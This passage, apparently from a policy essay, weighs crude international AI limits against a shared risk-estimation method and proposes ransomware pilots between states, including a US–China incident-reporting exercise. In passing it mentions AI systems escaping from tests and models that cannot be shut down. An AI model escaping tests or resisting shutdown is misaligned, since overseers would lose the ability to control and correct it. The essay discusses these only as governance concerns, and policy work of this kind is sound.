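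Governments could probably complete the first three steps within months, because these don't require secret evidence or access to private models. The panels would take longer. A state could stop after any step and keep what it had gained.

### The case against waiting

AI may change faster than states can work through seven steps. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) says that AI progress has already outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. In *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, Faisal (2026) reports that the institute's leaders told Burnham there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems.

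Dangerous abilities are also spreading faster. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the steps took two years, abilities that only the leading companies had at the start might by then have been available for anyone to download for more than a year.

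A government that doesn't want a limit could also use talks about method to delay one. It could keep asking for another scenario or a better test, and each request might be reasonable. International talks can also hold up national rules. Britain's government is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI bill, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That may be a sensible order, but if the G20 talks drag on, Britain could be left without either an international agreement or a national law.

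States could also agree on many limits without estimating a probability. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons regardless of how likely anyone is to use them. States could similarly forbid companies to run a model that they can't shut down, or to release one that completes a simulated attack on a company network. In Paris, the developers who signed committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, without having to estimate expected deaths first.

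These are good arguments against delaying every limit until states share an estimate. They are weaker against the early steps, because crude limits need some of the same work. A ban on releasing models that pass a certain test depends on the test's budget and tools, so two states with different protocols could apply it differently. Crude limits also go out of date: GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview can already complete a simulated attack of this kind, so a ban based on it would either cover models already in use or need an exception for them.

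How much precision states need depends on what they plan to do with the result. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a given response would prevent it. The response is worth its cost if

p × $1 trillion > cost of the response

where p is the probability of the catastrophe without the response. An emergency meeting that costs $1 million is worthwhile if p is above one in a million. Withholding a model at a cost of $10 billion is worthwhile only if p is above 1%. Two governments that put p at 0.1% and 10% would therefore agree to meet, but not to withhold the model. This suggests using crude triggers for cheap responses, such as the meetings in the Call for Control, and saving precise estimates for expensive ones.

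### Running both tracks

States could adopt a few crude limits now while they work on the method. They might start with testing before release, incident warnings and an emergency meeting when a model passes an agreed test. They could also ban actions that few governments would defend, such as running a model without any means of shutting it down.

Each crude limit could stay in force until states agreed on a replacement. A government that found the limit too strict would have a reason to finish the method instead of delaying it. But a state with no frontier developers might like the strict limit and obstruct anything more precise. To discourage this, states could fix a review date and let only those that had filed the common form vote on whether to keep the limit.

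The main risk of this approach is that emergency work may leave governments' few specialists no time for the method. The two tracks should therefore share tests and incident records wherever possible. The UK institute already plans to work in a similar order, first developing best practice with industry, which could later inform formal standards.

### Why start with ransomware

Cybercrime is the best domain for a pilot because it has more data than the others, all four powers already worry about it, and anyone can test open models' cyber abilities. Ransomware is a good choice within it because attacks are frequent, victims and insurers record some of the losses, and states can leave their own hackers out of the estimate. A biological pilot would rely almost entirely on expert judgement and require far more secrecy.

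Recent attacks also give governments a reason to take part. Burnham said in November that the speed and nature of an attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry suggested that the attackers had used AI tools.

States could already share reports of loss-of-control incidents, but they cannot yet make a shared estimate of catastrophic harm from loss of control. They can count how often AI systems escape from tests, but not how many of those escapes would lead to mass deaths. A successful ransomware pilot would not show that the method works for loss of control or biological threats. If the pilot failed, however, states would have little reason to trust the method for either.

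### A pilot with the United States and China

The two governments could begin with an exercise that doesn't require them to share secrets. Each would receive the same file on 20 public incidents, some involving its own companies, and decide separately which ones it would report to the other and how soon. They would then compare their answers. If each side reported half the cases at random, they would agree on about ten, so agreement on 18 would be a good sign. They could use the cases they disagreed about to identify which definitions to rewrite.

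Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says the US and China would not need to trust each other before setting up an alert channel for AI safety. He recommends named contacts, incident classes and emergency procedures (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted in the same article, questions whether the governments would use the channel effectively. American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, and regular drills would at least show whether officials answer.

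In a second stage, CAISI and its Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, could each test one Chinese and one American open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss, on the same ransomware tasks. Using a model from each country would make it harder for either side to use the results to disparage the other's industry. Singapore could compare the logs, since it has led joint tests and published its testing tools. The tasks would have to be public or harmless, because neither government would want to teach the other new ways to attack.

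Each government would then fill in the common form for criminal attacks on companies. Their totals might still differ widely, but both would know whether the difference came from the test score, the number of attackers or the assumed damage.

The dialogue began within trade negotiations, which is a weakness because a tariff dispute could stop the talks and trade officials are unlikely to test models themselves. Relations between the US and China are also poor. In September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to copy the output of US models, which China denied. The incident exercise is the part most likely to survive such disputes, because it costs little and commits neither side to a limit.

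### A pilot with neither

A group of other states could go further and faster. Britain, Canada, France and Japan all signed the Paris Declaration and belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so they could run the tests. Norway, Finland and the Netherlands could contribute experts and records of attacks. Some of these countries already cooperate. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) includes plans to explore coordinated evaluations, and Britain and Norway agreed in November to work more closely on AI security (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Gore-Langton reports in *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (2026) that the Dutch cabinet is looking for AI partners beyond the United States and China.

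The group should use open-weight models, so that every institute can test the same weights and no foreign government can interrupt the work by asking a developer to withhold access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK institute has no legal power to make companies share their models.

These states could pilot the first six steps on ransomware and publish everything that would not help an attacker. They could aim to finish before the 2027 G20 summit, so that Britain has a worked example to present to the United States and China. The pilot would also test whether outsiders can rebuild an estimate using the format and repository that the Paris signatories promised.

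The participants are friendly and have similar interests, so their results would be close to a best case. If their ranges for the same model still differed tenfold after they had shared tests and definitions, a numerical ceiling that also bound the United States and China would be premature. If the ranges were close, the group could adopt a trial ceiling for its own markets. That ceiling would do little to restrict a model that a developer in another country had already released for anyone to download.
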